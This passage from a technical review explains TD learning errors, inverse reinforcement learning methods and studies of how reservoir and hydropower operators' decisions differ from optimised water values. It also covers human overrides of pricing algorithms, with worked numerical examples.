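| Closest fit to the true values | 28 | 56 | 28 | 9.5 | 17.6 |
| TD learning | 13.8 | 27.5 | 13.8 | 24.4 | 3.9 |
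| Smallest Bellman error | 10.1 | 20.2 | 10.1 | 29.8 | 1.5 |

The TD solution's error is 2.6 times that of the closest fit, within the limit of 3.2. But the closest fit would be the worst guide to releases, because it gives a stored unit a value of 28 instead of 10.

Errors like these can change the sign of a value correction. The manager in the earlier example acts as if a stored unit were worth 12.63, 2.63 above the true value here. If a company used the TD estimates as its model value V_M, the manager would seem to undervalue water by 1.1.

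### Small Bellman errors and large value errors

In the last row of the table, both values are about 30 too low, yet the Bellman error is only 1.5. Adding a constant C to every correct value raises V(s) by C and r + γV(s') by γC, so the Bellman error is (1 − γ)C. At a discount factor of 0.9999, a shift of 1,000 produces a Bellman error of only 0.1.

Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 method by Nguyen that ignores constant shifts in the value function, since they don't affect decisions. The method subtracts the Bellman error in one reference state from the error in every other state, then minimises the squared differences. A constant shift cancels out, so the method can fit the shape of the value function without getting its level right. According to Rawat and Rust, this gives more accurate policies. They also cite a 2022 finding by Fujimoto and colleagues that Bellman error is a poor proxy for value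 error when a learner can learn only from a fixed log of data.

A learner that has only a log can't observe the Bellman error directly, because each visit to a state shows one next state instead of the average over all of them. It can square the TD error from each recorded transition, but this measures something else:

average squared TD error = (Bellman error)² + γ² × variance of V(s')

Minimising squared TD errors pulls the values of possible next states together because of the variance term. Kang and colleagues' second network corrects this distortion, which occurs even with a full table and unlimited data. Suppose that holding water in a half-full reservoir leads with equal probability to a high reservoir, which pays 50, or a low one, which pays 40, and the problem then ends. The correct values are 50 for high, 40 for low and 42.75 for half-full. Minimising the squared TD errors gives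 47.6, 42.4 and 42.75. The estimated value of a stored unit, which is the difference between high and low, drops from 10 to 5.3.

TD(0) gets all three values right because it treats the target as fixed and adjusts only the estimate for the earlier state. Approximate value iteration also keeps its targets fixed during each round of regression, but regression errors can accumulate over the rounds. With γ = 0.95 and the 20 rounds that Adusumilli and Eckardt suggest, their bound allows the total error to reach about 12 times the error of a single round, plus any remaining error from the starting guess.

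### How value errors affect returns

An error in the values reduces the return only if it changes a decision. Suppose every estimated value is within ε of the true value, and the discount factor is γ. The errors can make the chosen action look at most γε better than it is and the best action at most γε worse, so one decision loses at most 2γε. Over all future decisions, the loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, these limits are 1.9 and 38.

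Losses can be much smaller than this. In the original half-full reservoir example, releasing water at a price of 10 is worth 0.5 more than holding it. A learner that overvalues a high reservoir by 0.6 will hold the water and lose 0.5. At a price of 14, releasing is worth 4.5 more, so the same error doesn't change the decision. Small errors change decisions only when the options are nearly equal in value, so the resulting losses are small.

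A good return is weak evidence that the learned values are accurate. A company may be satisfied with a policy that earns almost as much as the best one, but it needs stronger evidence that the values are accurate before using them to measure a manager's value correction.

### Recovering known rewards in simulations

Some estimators work from logs that don't record rewards. Researchers can test them on simulated operators whose rewards they know. Adusumilli and Eckardt simulated firms that decide each period whether to be active in a market. Seven parameters determine a firm's profits, fixed costs and entry costs. The state consists of five continuous variables and whether the firm was active in the previous period.

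To generate the data, they gave each continuous variable six possible values, which makes 15,552 states, and solved the firm's problem with value iteration. They then drew choices for 3,000 firms over two periods and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. They gave their TD estimators no information about the grid or the transition probabilities.

| Estimator | Total mean squared error | Seconds per run |
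|---|---|---|
| Linear TD | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| Linear TD with locally robust correction | 0.105 | 3.70 |
| Approximate value iteration (random forest) | 0.067 | 44.69 |
| The same with locally robust correction | 0.097 | 76.55 |
| Euler-equation method | 0.068 | 0.99 |
| Standard estimator with discretised states | 1.109 | 0.94 |

Each total sums the mean squared errors of the seven parameters, whose true sizes range from 0.5 to 1.5. A total of 0.067 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1 per parameter, and a total of 1.109 to about 0.4.

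The standard estimator did badly because its grid was coarse. Splitting each variable at its median left some cells empty, so Adusumilli and Eckardt merged two of the variables and ended up with 16 combinations. The estimate of one profit parameter was −0.40 instead of −1. With a full table the standard and TD estimators would agree, so the large difference in accuracy comes from approximating the states, not from dynamic programming itself.

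The Euler-equation method of Aguirregabiria and Magesan was almost as accurate as approximate value iteration and about 45 times faster. But the form tested requires the decision-maker's previous action to be the only part of the state they can influence. A reservoir does not meet this condition, because its level depends on all past releases.

Linear TD was faster still, but its features included two products of variables that the researchers knew to affect profits. With the random forest, which averages many decision trees, they did not have to choose features, and Adusumilli and Eckardt consider this worth the extra time in many applications. The locally robust correction made the results slightly worse because there was little bias to remove and splitting the data in two increased the variance.

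The comparison did not include Rust's nested fixed point algorithm. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities carry over to that algorithm's reward parameters, so it loses its advantage in precision as the transition model gets richer. Dynamic programming may therefore suit a reservoir with one well-understood inflow, while TD estimation may suit a reservoir whose manager also watches snowpack, fuel prices and several rivers.

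Adusumilli and Eckardt also simulated a game in which five firms choose whether to enter each of 1,000 markets. The estimated effect of competition on profits depended on the features used. The true effect was 1, but the average estimate was 0.90 with second-order polynomials, 0.69 with third-order and 0.51 with fourth-order. With 3,000 markets, these averages rose to 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82. Adusumilli and Eckardt describe their method as fairly robust to the choice of features, but with 1,000 markets the average fourth-order estimate was only about half the true effect.

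The test for choosing features compares squared TD errors on held-out data. It consistently selected the second-order polynomial, which was the right choice here, although the variance term can make the test favour values that are too flat.

### Speed and accuracy with simulated histories

Khwaja and Srivastava tested how well their simulation method computes values once the transition and choice probabilities have been estimated. In both their models, the current state and action fully determine the next state. Their repeated runs used new simulated paths but the same data. The errors below are therefore mostly numerical, and much smaller than a researcher would face with a short log from an unpredictable river.

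The first model was a five-state machine replacement problem with a discount factor of 0.9 and a true replacement cost of 4. The older simulation method needed 50-step paths to reduce the error in this cost to 0.004. The TD version had an error of 0.005 with 10-step paths and took about a tenth of the computing time. Khwaja and Srivastava's simpler alternative, which treats every point on a path as a new starting point, was much less accurate, estimating the cost at 2.90 with 10-step paths and 3.55 with 50-step paths.

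The TD version also depended on the step size, and 0.5 worked best. With 0.1, the estimates improved only gradually as the paths got longer, and with 0.9, they failed to converge for several path lengths.

The second model describes a consumer who orders recipes while salt, sugar and saturated fat accumulate. It has eight versions, with 3,891 to 5.77 million state-action pairs. The table shows the results for the largest, which has about half a million states with eleven choices in each. The true cost of skipping an order in this version is 15.

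| Path length | Older method: estimated cost | Older method: hours | TD version: estimated cost | TD version: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 8.26 | 7.60 | 14.98 | 7.59 |
| 10 steps | 10.23 | 13.63 | 14.99 | 13.33 |
| 50 steps | unfinished after 24 hours | – | unfinished after 24 hours | – |

With paths of equal length, the TD version was far more accurate than the older method but no faster. It saves time because it needs shorter paths. In the seven smaller versions, it was 6 to 14 times as fast with 5-step paths as the older method was with 50-step paths. The older method was more accurate in some of these comparisons, but the TD version's error in the cost of skipping was always below 0.3 per cent.

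The advantage was larger when the future mattered more. In the smallest version with a discount factor of 0.995, the TD version took 0.3 minutes with 10-step paths, while the older method took 23 minutes with 500-step paths. The TD version was also more accurate on four of the five parameters. But 5-step paths were too short in this case, and with them the TD version estimated the cost of skipping at 3.64 instead of 5.

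### Learned policies in hydropower

Hydropower companies commonly plan with stochastic dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation with uncertain inflows and prices. The grid of storage levels it uses becomes too large with many reservoirs, so planners also use stochastic dual dynamic programming (SDDP), which approximates the value function with a set of planes. SDDP simulates the system forward to find relevant storage levels, then works backwards from the end to add planes at those levels. It is guaranteed to converge only if the problem is linear and the random inputs are independent from one stage to the next.

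In the talk *Bridging the Gap Between Reinforcement Learning and SDDP for Hydropower Scheduling*, Hjelmeland (2022) reported a benchmark of reinforcement learning against a conventional planning model, carried out with a Norwegian power producer. Reinforcement learning was on par on weekly values but scored about 20 per cent worse when it had to handle hourly decisions, and the talk concluded that SDDP was still the better method.

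One likely reason is that SDDP uses a mathematical solver for the decisions within each stage, while the reinforcement learner has to learn those decisions too. Hjelmeland proposed combining the two, with a neural network for the value function and a solver for the releases. In a test with one reservoir, the solution was sensitive to the network's random starting weights.

Reinforcement learning outperformed stochastic dynamic programming in a study of the Huanren reservoir in north-eastern China. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Hydropower Reservoir Operation* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2021) trained a deep Q-network on 400 years of synthetic inflows and tested it on observed inflows from 1980 to 2010. The network generated more energy and met the required minimum output more reliably.

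No policy can beat an exact dynamic programming solution on the problem it was computed for, so a learned policy can do better only if the dynamic programming model simplified the river or the reservoir. The Huanren model divided inflows and water levels into intervals. Xu and colleagues found that finer water-level intervals improved their learner, and they used the best-performing intervals in the comparison, which may explain part of the learner's advantage.

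The values from the two methods were not comparable in any case. Xu and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.85 per ten-day period because it made the network learn best, while their stochastic dynamic programming equation had no discounting. At that rate, water used three months later has less than a quarter of the weight of water used today. The network's releases may still be good, but its Q-values are not water values as a planner would define them.

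Xu and colleagues also computed the best possible operation with all future inflows known. No real policy could reach this benchmark, because part of the shortfall comes from not knowing future inflows. *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses dynamic programming to compute the optimal profit for a pumped-storage reservoir, while the learned operator has to trade electricity without knowing future prices.

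More recent hydropower studies have mostly used other benchmarks. In *Managing short-term hydropower production with a multi-agent reinforcement learning model*, Villeneuve, Séguin and colleagues (2026) trained one learner for each of two Rio Tinto plants in Québec to plan 96 hours of releases. On eight test cases, the learners produced on average 3.34 per cent more energy than the plants' past operation. They did worse overall than mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method that can handle on-off decisions such as starting a turbine.

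The learners' reward favoured steady releases and storage close to set targets. It did not include energy, so the extra energy was a by-product. The comparison therefore can't show how close the learners came to the best return for their own reward. Villeneuve and colleagues suggest adding energy to the reward in future work.

They also summarise a 2025 study by Castro-Freibott and colleagues, in which mixed-integer programming beat three reinforcement learning methods on a system of two reservoirs, while one of the learners scaled better to a simulated system of six. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for complex hydropower management* (2025) reported an economic gain of up to 9.43 per cent over past operation in Ecuador, but did not compare its learner with dynamic programming. The gain therefore does not show how close the learned policy was to optimal, since even a mediocre policy could improve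 on poor past operation.

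## Why do operators' values differ from optimised ones?

Khadem, Rougé and Harou (2020) measured something very close to an operator's value correction at 30 reservoirs in California's Central Valley. In *What do economic water storage valuations reveal about optimal vs. historical water management?*, they calculated what water left in each reservoir at the end of the year should be worth to the region, and what it would have to be worth for the historical operation to make sense.

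### Thirty reservoirs in California

California gets most of its water in the north in winter and early spring, and uses most of it further south in late spring and summer. In droughts, the Central Valley relies more on groundwater. Reservoir managers have to decide how much water to have left in storage on 30 September, when the water year ends, in case the next winter is dry.

Khadem and colleagues assume that the value of one more unit of stored water falls in a straight line as the reservoir fills:

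P(S) = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁)(S − S_min)/(S_max − S_min)

Here S is the storage level, and p₁ and p₂ are the water values at the lowest and highest levels. Adding up P from the lowest level to S gives the total value of the water carried over, which is a value function for the end of the year. Each reservoir needs its own p₁ and p₂, so the valley needs 60 numbers.

For any choice of these 60 numbers, an economic model simulates the 72 years from 1922 to 1993, one year at a time. In each year it allocates water month by month to maximise the benefits to cities, farms and power stations, minus costs such as pumping, plus the value of the water left in September. The model is given the current year's inflows in advance, but not the next year's. Khadem and colleagues consider this reasonable because early-spring snowpack measurements predict the rest of the year's runoff fairly well.

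A search program found the optimised values by choosing the 60 numbers that maximised total benefits over the 72 years. It then found the historical values by choosing the 60 numbers that minimised the squared differences between simulated and historical storage. Both searches used the same model of the valley, so the historical water value minus the optimised one is the slope of the value correction Δ.

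Measured storage was not available for every reservoir and year, so the historical storage came from an earlier model run constrained to reproduce past operation. At Shasta, the largest reservoir, this run closely matches the measured levels.

The historical values were higher than the optimised ones at 21 of the 30 reservoirs, including all seven with more than a billion cubic metres of usable storage. Weighted by usable storage, the historical values average about 27 dollars per thousand cubic metres, compared with 17 for the optimised values. The table shows water values in the same units for those seven reservoirs and two of the other nine, where the historical values were not higher.

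| Reservoir | Usable storage (million m³) | Historical value | Optimised value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shasta | 3,344 | 45.6 | 29.6 | 16.0 |
| Oroville | 2,682 | 44.0 | 22.3 | 21.7 |
| San Luis | 1,958 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Berryessa | 1,926 | 18.9 | 10.7 | 8.2 |
| Don Pedro | 1,727 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 16.3 |
| New Melones | 1,507 | 41.6 | 19.5 | 22.1 |
| Pine Flat | 1,177 | 35.7 | 5.8 | 29.9 |
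| Folsom | 701 | 16.7 | 35.0 | −18.2 |
| New Hogan | 263 | 0.2 | 15.4 | −15.2 |

The historical operation saved water in the large reservoirs and drew first on groundwater and small reservoirs. Drawing first on a small reservoir can be a problem when it is a town's only supply, as New Hogan is for Stockton. Unmet demand in an average year was 80 per cent higher than under the optimised operation, and the average cost of pumping a unit of groundwater was 5 per cent higher.

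Khadem and colleagues suggest that managers had to follow rules that the model leaves out. For example, salmon need cold water, which has to come from deep lakes. The optimised operation also ignores existing water rights and contracts. Surface water rights encouraged managers to conserve surface water, while California had no strong institutions for managing groundwater. Khadem and colleagues also speculate that cheap energy encouraged pumping.

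They tested whether attitudes to risk could explain the gap, using the Arrow–Pratt coefficient −V″/V′, which measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as storage rises. Summed over the reservoirs at average storage, the coefficients were 0.157 for the historical values and 0.372 for the optimised ones. This suggests that the historical operation was less risk-averse, but the comparison is a poor test of the managers' attitudes. The optimiser maximises total benefits and has no aversion to risk, so its coefficient only shows how quickly extra water becomes less useful.

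The 80 per cent figure probably overstates what managers could have achieved. The search chose its 60 numbers with all 72 years of inflows available, whereas a manager in 1930 could not know about the drought of 1976. The values for individual reservoirs are also uncertain. Once stored water is valuable enough for a reservoir to be full every September, any higher value leads to the same operation. Khadem and colleagues made the search favour low values for this reason but still found a range of valuations that reproduced the historical storage about equally well.

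### The operator of Lake Como

The Central Valley study estimated the value of stored water without examining which goals produced it. Researchers in Milan have tried to identify the goals behind the operation of Lake Como in northern Italy. Farmers downstream want the lake to store snowmelt from May to July so they can irrigate in summer, but a high lake can flood the city of Como.

In *Integrating Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Direct Policy Search*, Giuliani and Castelletti (2024) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer from a lake's history how its operator weighed flood control against water supply. They then used this weighting as the reward and searched for the release policy that maximised it. In simulation, this policy closely approximated the lake's observed behaviour. Most global hydrological models are much cruder, using fixed rules that distinguish only between irrigation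 reservoirs and all others (Giuliani and Castelletti, 2024, *Inferring human preferences in multisector systems via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

The close match in lake levels supports the inferred weighting, since a very different weighting should have produced different levels. But other goals could have produced similar levels, and the researchers chose in advance which goals to consider.

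An earlier study by the group, *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning* (Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues, 2021), shows how IRL can extract such weights from a log without a model of the lake. It uses the fact that no small change to an optimal policy can increase its expected reward. Suppose that releasing slightly more water would reduce expected flood damage by 2 units and increase irrigation shortages by 3. If the operator's policy is optimal, the weighted effects must cancel, so the operator must give flood damage a weight of 0.6 and shortages 0.4.

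Likmeta and colleagues fitted a rule that predicts each day's release from the lake level, the demand for water, the previous day's inflow and the releases on the previous two days. They then estimated how small changes to this rule would affect the discounted totals for floods, unmet demand and droughts. Finally, they looked for non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that brought the weighted sum of these effects as close to zero as possible, allowing for the uncertainty in each estimate.

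For the whole period from 1946 to 2010, the weights were 0.47 for floods, 0.34 for unmet demand and 0.19 for droughts. The operator was almost Pareto efficient, meaning hardly any policy could have improved flood control without worsening water supply, or the reverse. Optimising for irrigation alone would often have led to different decisions from the operator's, but there was little sign of waste once flood control was included.

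Likmeta and colleagues divided the record into five periods and found that the weights changed over time. From 1960 to 1988, unmet demand had the largest weight, at 0.47, and floods had 0.33. The lake reached its highest level on record in 1987, and from 1989 to 2002 the weight on floods was 0.94. After severe droughts in the 2000s, the weights for 2003 to 2010 were 0.59 for droughts and 0.41 for unmet demand, which leaves no weight on floods.

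The operator is unlikely to have stopped caring about floods in 2003. In a run of dry years, few decisions involve a risk of flooding, so the log may contain little evidence about how much the operator wants to avoid floods. Likmeta and colleagues needed expert knowledge to choose the number of periods, and they report that the results depend heavily on how they defined the three goals.

Another possibility is that recent events changed the operator's expectations. *Identifying and Modeling Dynamic Preference Evolution in Multipurpose Water Resources Systems* (Mason, Giuliani and colleagues, 2018) models this as availability bias, the tendency to judge events more likely when examples come easily to mind. In this model, poor results on one goal shift the operator's preference towards that goal. The model captured such shifts in a test on a synthetic lake.

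*Modelling Tradeoffs Evolution in Multipurpose Water Systems Operation in Response to Extreme Events* (Mason, Gazzotti and colleagues, 2015) models the policy of Lake Como's operator as a compromise between virtual negotiators, each representing one goal. The model reproduced about 50 years of releases well, including changes after floods and droughts. If availability bias caused those changes, some of what looks like a new preference is a mistaken belief about the weather. But an operator who correctly noticed that the climate was getting drier would have changed the releases in much the same way.

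### Four explanations and how to test them

The manager of the half-full reservoir acts as if a stored unit of water were worth 12.63, although the model values it at 10. Suppose the model's figure averages two equally likely outcomes, a dry season in which the unit is worth 15 and a wet one in which it is worth 5. Four different managers could then have almost exactly the same value correction.

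| Explanation | The manager's view | Value of a stored unit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing goal or constraint | A full lake is worth an extra 2.6 to visitors | 10 + 2.6 = 12.6 |
| Private information | The snowpack shows a 76% chance of a dry season, and this is right | 0.24 × 5 + 0.76 × 15 = 12.6 |
| Attitude to risk | The chance is 50%, but money counts 1.35 times as much in a dry season | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1.35 × 15 = 12.6 |
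| Error | The chance is 76%, although it is really 50% | 0.24 × 5 + 0.76 × 15 = 12.6 |

Revenue records can help identify the manager with private information. The stored unit earns revenue next week, so its value must be multiplied by the discount factor of 0.95 before it is compared with today's price. At a price of 10, this manager gains about 2 on average by holding the unit instead of releasing it, because the unit will earn 12.6 on average, which is about 12 after discounting. The other three managers lose 0.5 in revenue by holding theirs, because their unit will earn only 10 on average, which is 9.5 after discounting.

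Weather records also show whether the manager had private information or made an error. If dry seasons follow 76 per cent of the manager's holds, the manager had information that the model lacked. If they follow only 50 per cent, the manager was too pessimistic. About 30 independent cases would usually be enough to distinguish these rates, but holds in the same season share the same weather, so collecting enough could take decades. A company could get an answer sooner by comparing each week's forecast with the inflow that followed. Inflows suit this test because releasing water does not affect the rain, whereas a doctor's treatment affects the patient's outcome.

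The company can test for a missing goal by checking whether the correction shrinks or disappears at times or places where the goal does not apply. A manager who holds water for summer visitors should have no such correction in winter. If California's managers kept water for salmon, the gap should be smaller at dams with no salmon downstream. The company can also add the suspected goal to the model and see whether the correction shrinks. For example, *Balancing operator's risk averseness in model predictive control for real-time reservoir flood control* includes in its flood-control model a preference for few, small changes to the planned releases, because models that leave out such practical concerns have seen little use in real operation.

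Operators' values sometimes differ from optimised ones because the model has a serious flaw. In the late 1990s the power company Mercury developed a planning tool for its dams on New Zealand's Waikato River. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation of a Cascade River System* (Waddington, 2025) reports that the tool gave no value to water left at the end of its plan, which covered a couple of days. Its plans therefore often emptied all the lakes, which made the next day's operation inefficient or impossible. A controller who rightly kept some water back would have had a large value correction.

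Attitude to risk is harder to separate from pessimism, because both lead a manager to save water for a drought. One possible test is to sell the company a fairly priced financial contract that pays out in dry seasons. If the contract covers the whole loss, a manager who fears losing money no longer has a reason to hold extra water, but a pessimistic manager still does. The test would fail if the manager mainly feared being blamed for a shortage, since the contract would not prevent the blame.

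Error is often the explanation left when the others fail, so it is easy to overuse. Decisions that serve a goal nobody thought to test for would also look like errors. Error becomes a much more convincing explanation if managers are shown the consequences of their decisions, agree that they misjudged the odds, and start to act differently.

### When people can override an algorithm

Company records show what happened after a manager overrode a recommendation, but not what the recommendation would have achieved. Field experiments solve this problem by allowing some overrides and blocking others at random. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) reports two such experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer.

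Zalando's algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers can override it with a lower price. They know about fashion trends that the algorithm may miss, but they apply the same discount in every country, even where demand differs. Their overrides covered about 7 per cent of daily prices and 15 per cent of revenue.

The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. It included only overrides that Zalando expected to perform poorly, based on the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. Blocking these overrides significantly increased profits, and the gain was greatest for the overrides predicted to perform worst.

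The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and included the whole range of overrides. Blocking all of them reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. Overrides with good predictions increased profits. Blocking those with poor predictions again raised profits, but this time not statistically significantly, probably because the group was smaller.

Some of the managers' overrides therefore helped and others did harm, and Zalando could partly predict which. A company that cared about revenue as well as profit would have more reason to keep the overrides than one that cared only about profit.

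Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, found similar results at another retailer, a seller of car parts whose merchants could override a decision tool. The overrides significantly reduced profitability overall, but the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining products. One plausible reason is that the tool has less sales history for newer products, so a merchant's knowledge matters more.

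Averages can also miss the value of preventing rare disasters. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) describes how automated pricing once priced a textbook at 23 million dollars. In another case, thousands of products went on sale for a penny each, costing some small sellers up to 100,000 pounds. Someone able to override those prices could have prevented the losses.

### Finding mistakes in workers' records

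If some departures are errors, a company can try to correct them without replacing the operators. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) presents an algorithm that compares workers' recorded decisions with an optimal policy and turns the most important difference into a simple tip.

Each tip has the form "if this condition holds, take action a". Let π_H be the workers' policy, estimated from their records, and let J be the expected total reward of a policy. The best tip ρ is the one that maximises

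J(π_H ⊕ ρ)

where π_H ⊕ ρ means following the tip when its condition holds and the workers' usual policy otherwise. The records cannot show this reward directly, because following a tip changes which situations the worker meets later. The algorithm therefore uses an approximation. It compares the workers' actions with those of a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and gives more weight to differences that affect long-term performance.

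Bastani and colleagues tested the tips in an online game in which players run a virtual kitchen, assigning tasks to workers with different skills and trying to complete orders quickly. Players sometimes do better to leave a worker idle until a more suitable task comes up, much as a dam manager may do better to hold water for later. Some players kept the same kitchen for three rounds. Others lost their chef after two rounds and had to adapt over the next four.

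Players who received the algorithm's tips performed substantially better than those who received no tip or a tip chosen by simpler methods. As the players with the algorithm's tips gained experience, they also found improvements that the tips did not cover.

The players' improvement is good evidence that they had been making mistakes. The game's goal was fixed and the players knew little that the algorithm didn't, which rules out most other explanations for their original choices. The same method would be riskier on a real river, where a tip might steer a manager away from protecting salmon that the model leaves out.

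### A learned controller on the Waikato River

Mercury's controllers on the Waikato River mainly try to generate enough electricity without breaching any operating constraint, such as a maximum lake level. They also try to run the stations efficiently. A 1 per cent improvement in efficiency would produce about 40 gigawatt-hours more electricity a year, worth roughly 6 million New Zealand dollars.

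Waddington trained a reinforcement learner in a simulation of the river and tested it on 200 episodes, each lasting up to about a week. It breached a constraint in 34 per cent of them, whereas the historical data contained no breaches. In 18 per cent of all episodes, it avoided breaches and was more efficient than the human controllers had been.

The learner lost an average of 15.4 megawatts to inefficient operation. The controllers lost 23.9, even after Waddington removed the worst 15 per cent of historical episodes. But some of their losses came from spilling water when Lake Taupō, at the top of the river, was too full, and the simulation did not include such spills. Without spill, the controllers' average was 15.9, almost the same as the learner's. For some years the learner also received the actual inflows and generation instead of forecasts, an advantage the controllers did not have.

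At stations with small lakes, a little spare room or spare water can prevent a breach, and two such stations accounted for 87 per cent of the learner's breaches. A model that optimised only efficiency would still treat much of the controllers' caution as a mistake. Waddington considered letting a controller follow the learner's advice until a breach seemed likely and then take over, but warned that this might be no better than leaving the controller in charge throughout.

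## How does inverse reinforcement learning allow for random mistakes?

A company that knows its operators' goal can find mistakes by comparing their decisions with better ones, as Bastani and colleagues did in the kitchen game. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has to infer the goal from the same decisions that contain the mistakes. The first IRL methods assumed that the observed decisions contained no mistakes.

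### One bad week

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats the observed behaviour as optimal, so each recorded action must have a Q value at least as high as every alternative. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, as Rawat and Rust describe. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also added a penalty to favour rewards that are zero in most states.

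A log of 100 weeks shows what a single mistake can do. Treat each week as a separate problem. Releasing water is worth w times the price, where w is the weight the manager gives to revenue. Holding it is worth 0.95D, where D is the value the manager puts on having a stored unit next week. In 60 weeks the price was 10 and the manager held. In 39 weeks it was 14 and the manager released. Therefore

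10w ≤ 0.95D ≤ 14w

With w = 1, a stored unit is worth between 10.53 and 14.74 to this manager. In the remaining week the price was 6, and the manager misread a gauge and released. This adds the condition 0.95D ≤ 6w, which no positive w can satisfy together with the conditions from the other 99 weeks. Those weeks also rule out a negative w, so the only solution is w = D = 0, which would mean the manager cares about nothing. If the method requires a positive margin, there is no solution. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto also state that the constraints are infeasible unless the expert is optimal.

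### Copying the expert's totals

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume only that the expert is trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features, "without necessarily succeeding". They look for a policy whose expected discounted feature totals match the expert's. A policy's value is the weighted sum of these totals, so two policies with equal totals are equally good under any weights.

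Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the set. It repeats this until the margin is small. Some mixture of the policies in the set then does about as well as the expert under the true weights, although the algorithm may never find those weights.

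The expert's mistakes lower the learner's earnings too. In the 100 weeks, the manager held 60 times and earned 552. If a stored unit is worth 12.63, the manager's mistake left those earnings 6 short of the best, and any policy with the same totals falls short by the same amount. More than one mixture of policies can also match an imperfect expert's totals, and Abbeel and Ng give no rule for choosing among them.

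### Maximum entropy

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) consider all probability distributions over paths that match the expert's average feature totals. They choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further preference between paths.

Let f(ζ) be the feature totals along a path ζ. The method maximises −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), subject to the probabilities adding up to 1 and the average of f(ζ) equalling the expert's average, f̃. Attaching a multiplier θ to the second condition and setting the derivative to zero makes ln P(ζ) equal to θ·f(ζ) plus a constant, so

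P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Σ exp(θ·f(ζ'))

The multipliers θ are the reward weights, in units of the noise scale σ. Finding them is the same as maximising the likelihood of the recorded paths, and the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

The gradient is the expert's average totals minus the model's. If the model holds water less often than the manager did, the next step raises the reward for a high reservoir level.

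For the 100-week log, the fit gives a stored unit a value of about 12.6, with a noise scale of 0.57. It predicts two releases at a price of 10, 38 at a price of 14 and almost none at 6. The total of 40 releases and the revenue of 552 match the log exactly. One mistake no longer ruins the estimate, and it even helps pin down the value, because without it any value between 10.53 and 14.74 could fit the log perfectly as the noise approached zero.

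But the fitted model gives the slip a probability of only about 3 in 100,000, and accounts for it with smaller slips that never happened. The softmax rule makes mistakes rarer the more they lose. An action that is worse by L has odds of exp(−L/σ) relative to the better one. With σ = 2, a manager who agrees with the model's water value holds in 43.8 per cent of weeks at a price of 10, where holding loses 0.5, and in 9.5 per cent at a price of 14, where it loses 4.5. This is a reasonable description of someone judging close calls, but a poor one of someone misreading a gauge, because the gauge is no easier to read when the stakes are high.

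The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so the algorithm avoids listing them. A backward pass starts at the end of the problem and computes the value of each state under the trial weights θ, then uses those values to compute the choice probabilities. A forward pass starts from the initial states and uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying the visits by the features gives the model's totals. The algorithm then moves θ along the gradient and repeats both passes until the model's totals match the observed ones.

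The 2008 version suits road networks, where a turn leads to a known street. On a river, it can overvalue risky actions because it averages the exponentials of uncertain outcomes. With σ = 2, an action that is equally likely to lead to 15 or 5 is valued at 13.6 instead of the average, 10. Rawat and Rust describe this as a risk-seeking bias. A 2010 version, maximum causal entropy IRL, removes this bias by counting only the randomness in the operator's choices. Its backward pass solves the same soft Bellman equation that Rust used for Harold Zurcher's engines.

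### A distribution over rewards

Maximum entropy IRL returns one set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute how probable each possible reward is, given the log. They start with a prior P(R) over rewards and assume that the expert chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(αQ(s,a)), where Q is the action value of the best policy for R. The parameter α expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, and equals 1/σ. Bayes' rule then gives

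P(R | log) ∝ P(R) Π [exp(αQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s,b))]

where the product runs over the recorded decisions.

Suppose a stored unit is worth either 10 or 12.63 to the manager, with equal prior probability, and σ is 2. After ten weeks at a price of 10, with seven holds and three releases, the probability that the unit is worth 12.63 is 80 per cent. A release at a price of 6 then lowers it to 56 per cent. The method that assumes exact optimality would have ruled out both values.

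With many states, nobody can list all the rewards, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, keeps a current reward and its best policy, and proposes a small change to the reward. If the policy is no longer optimal, a few rounds of policy iteration usually repair it. The algorithm always accepts a change that makes the reward more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. The average of the visited rewards estimates the mean reward, and the best policy for that mean has the lowest expected loss. A later version by Choi and Kim looks only for the most probable reward, for which an observer can follow the gradient

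α Σ [∇Q(s,a) − Σ π(b|s) ∇Q(s,b)] + ∇ ln P(R)

where the outer sum runs over the log and the inner one over all actions b.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on simulated experts that had either stopped learning before reaching the best policy or looked only a limited number of steps ahead. In randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, it recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies came closer in value to the best policy.

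### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

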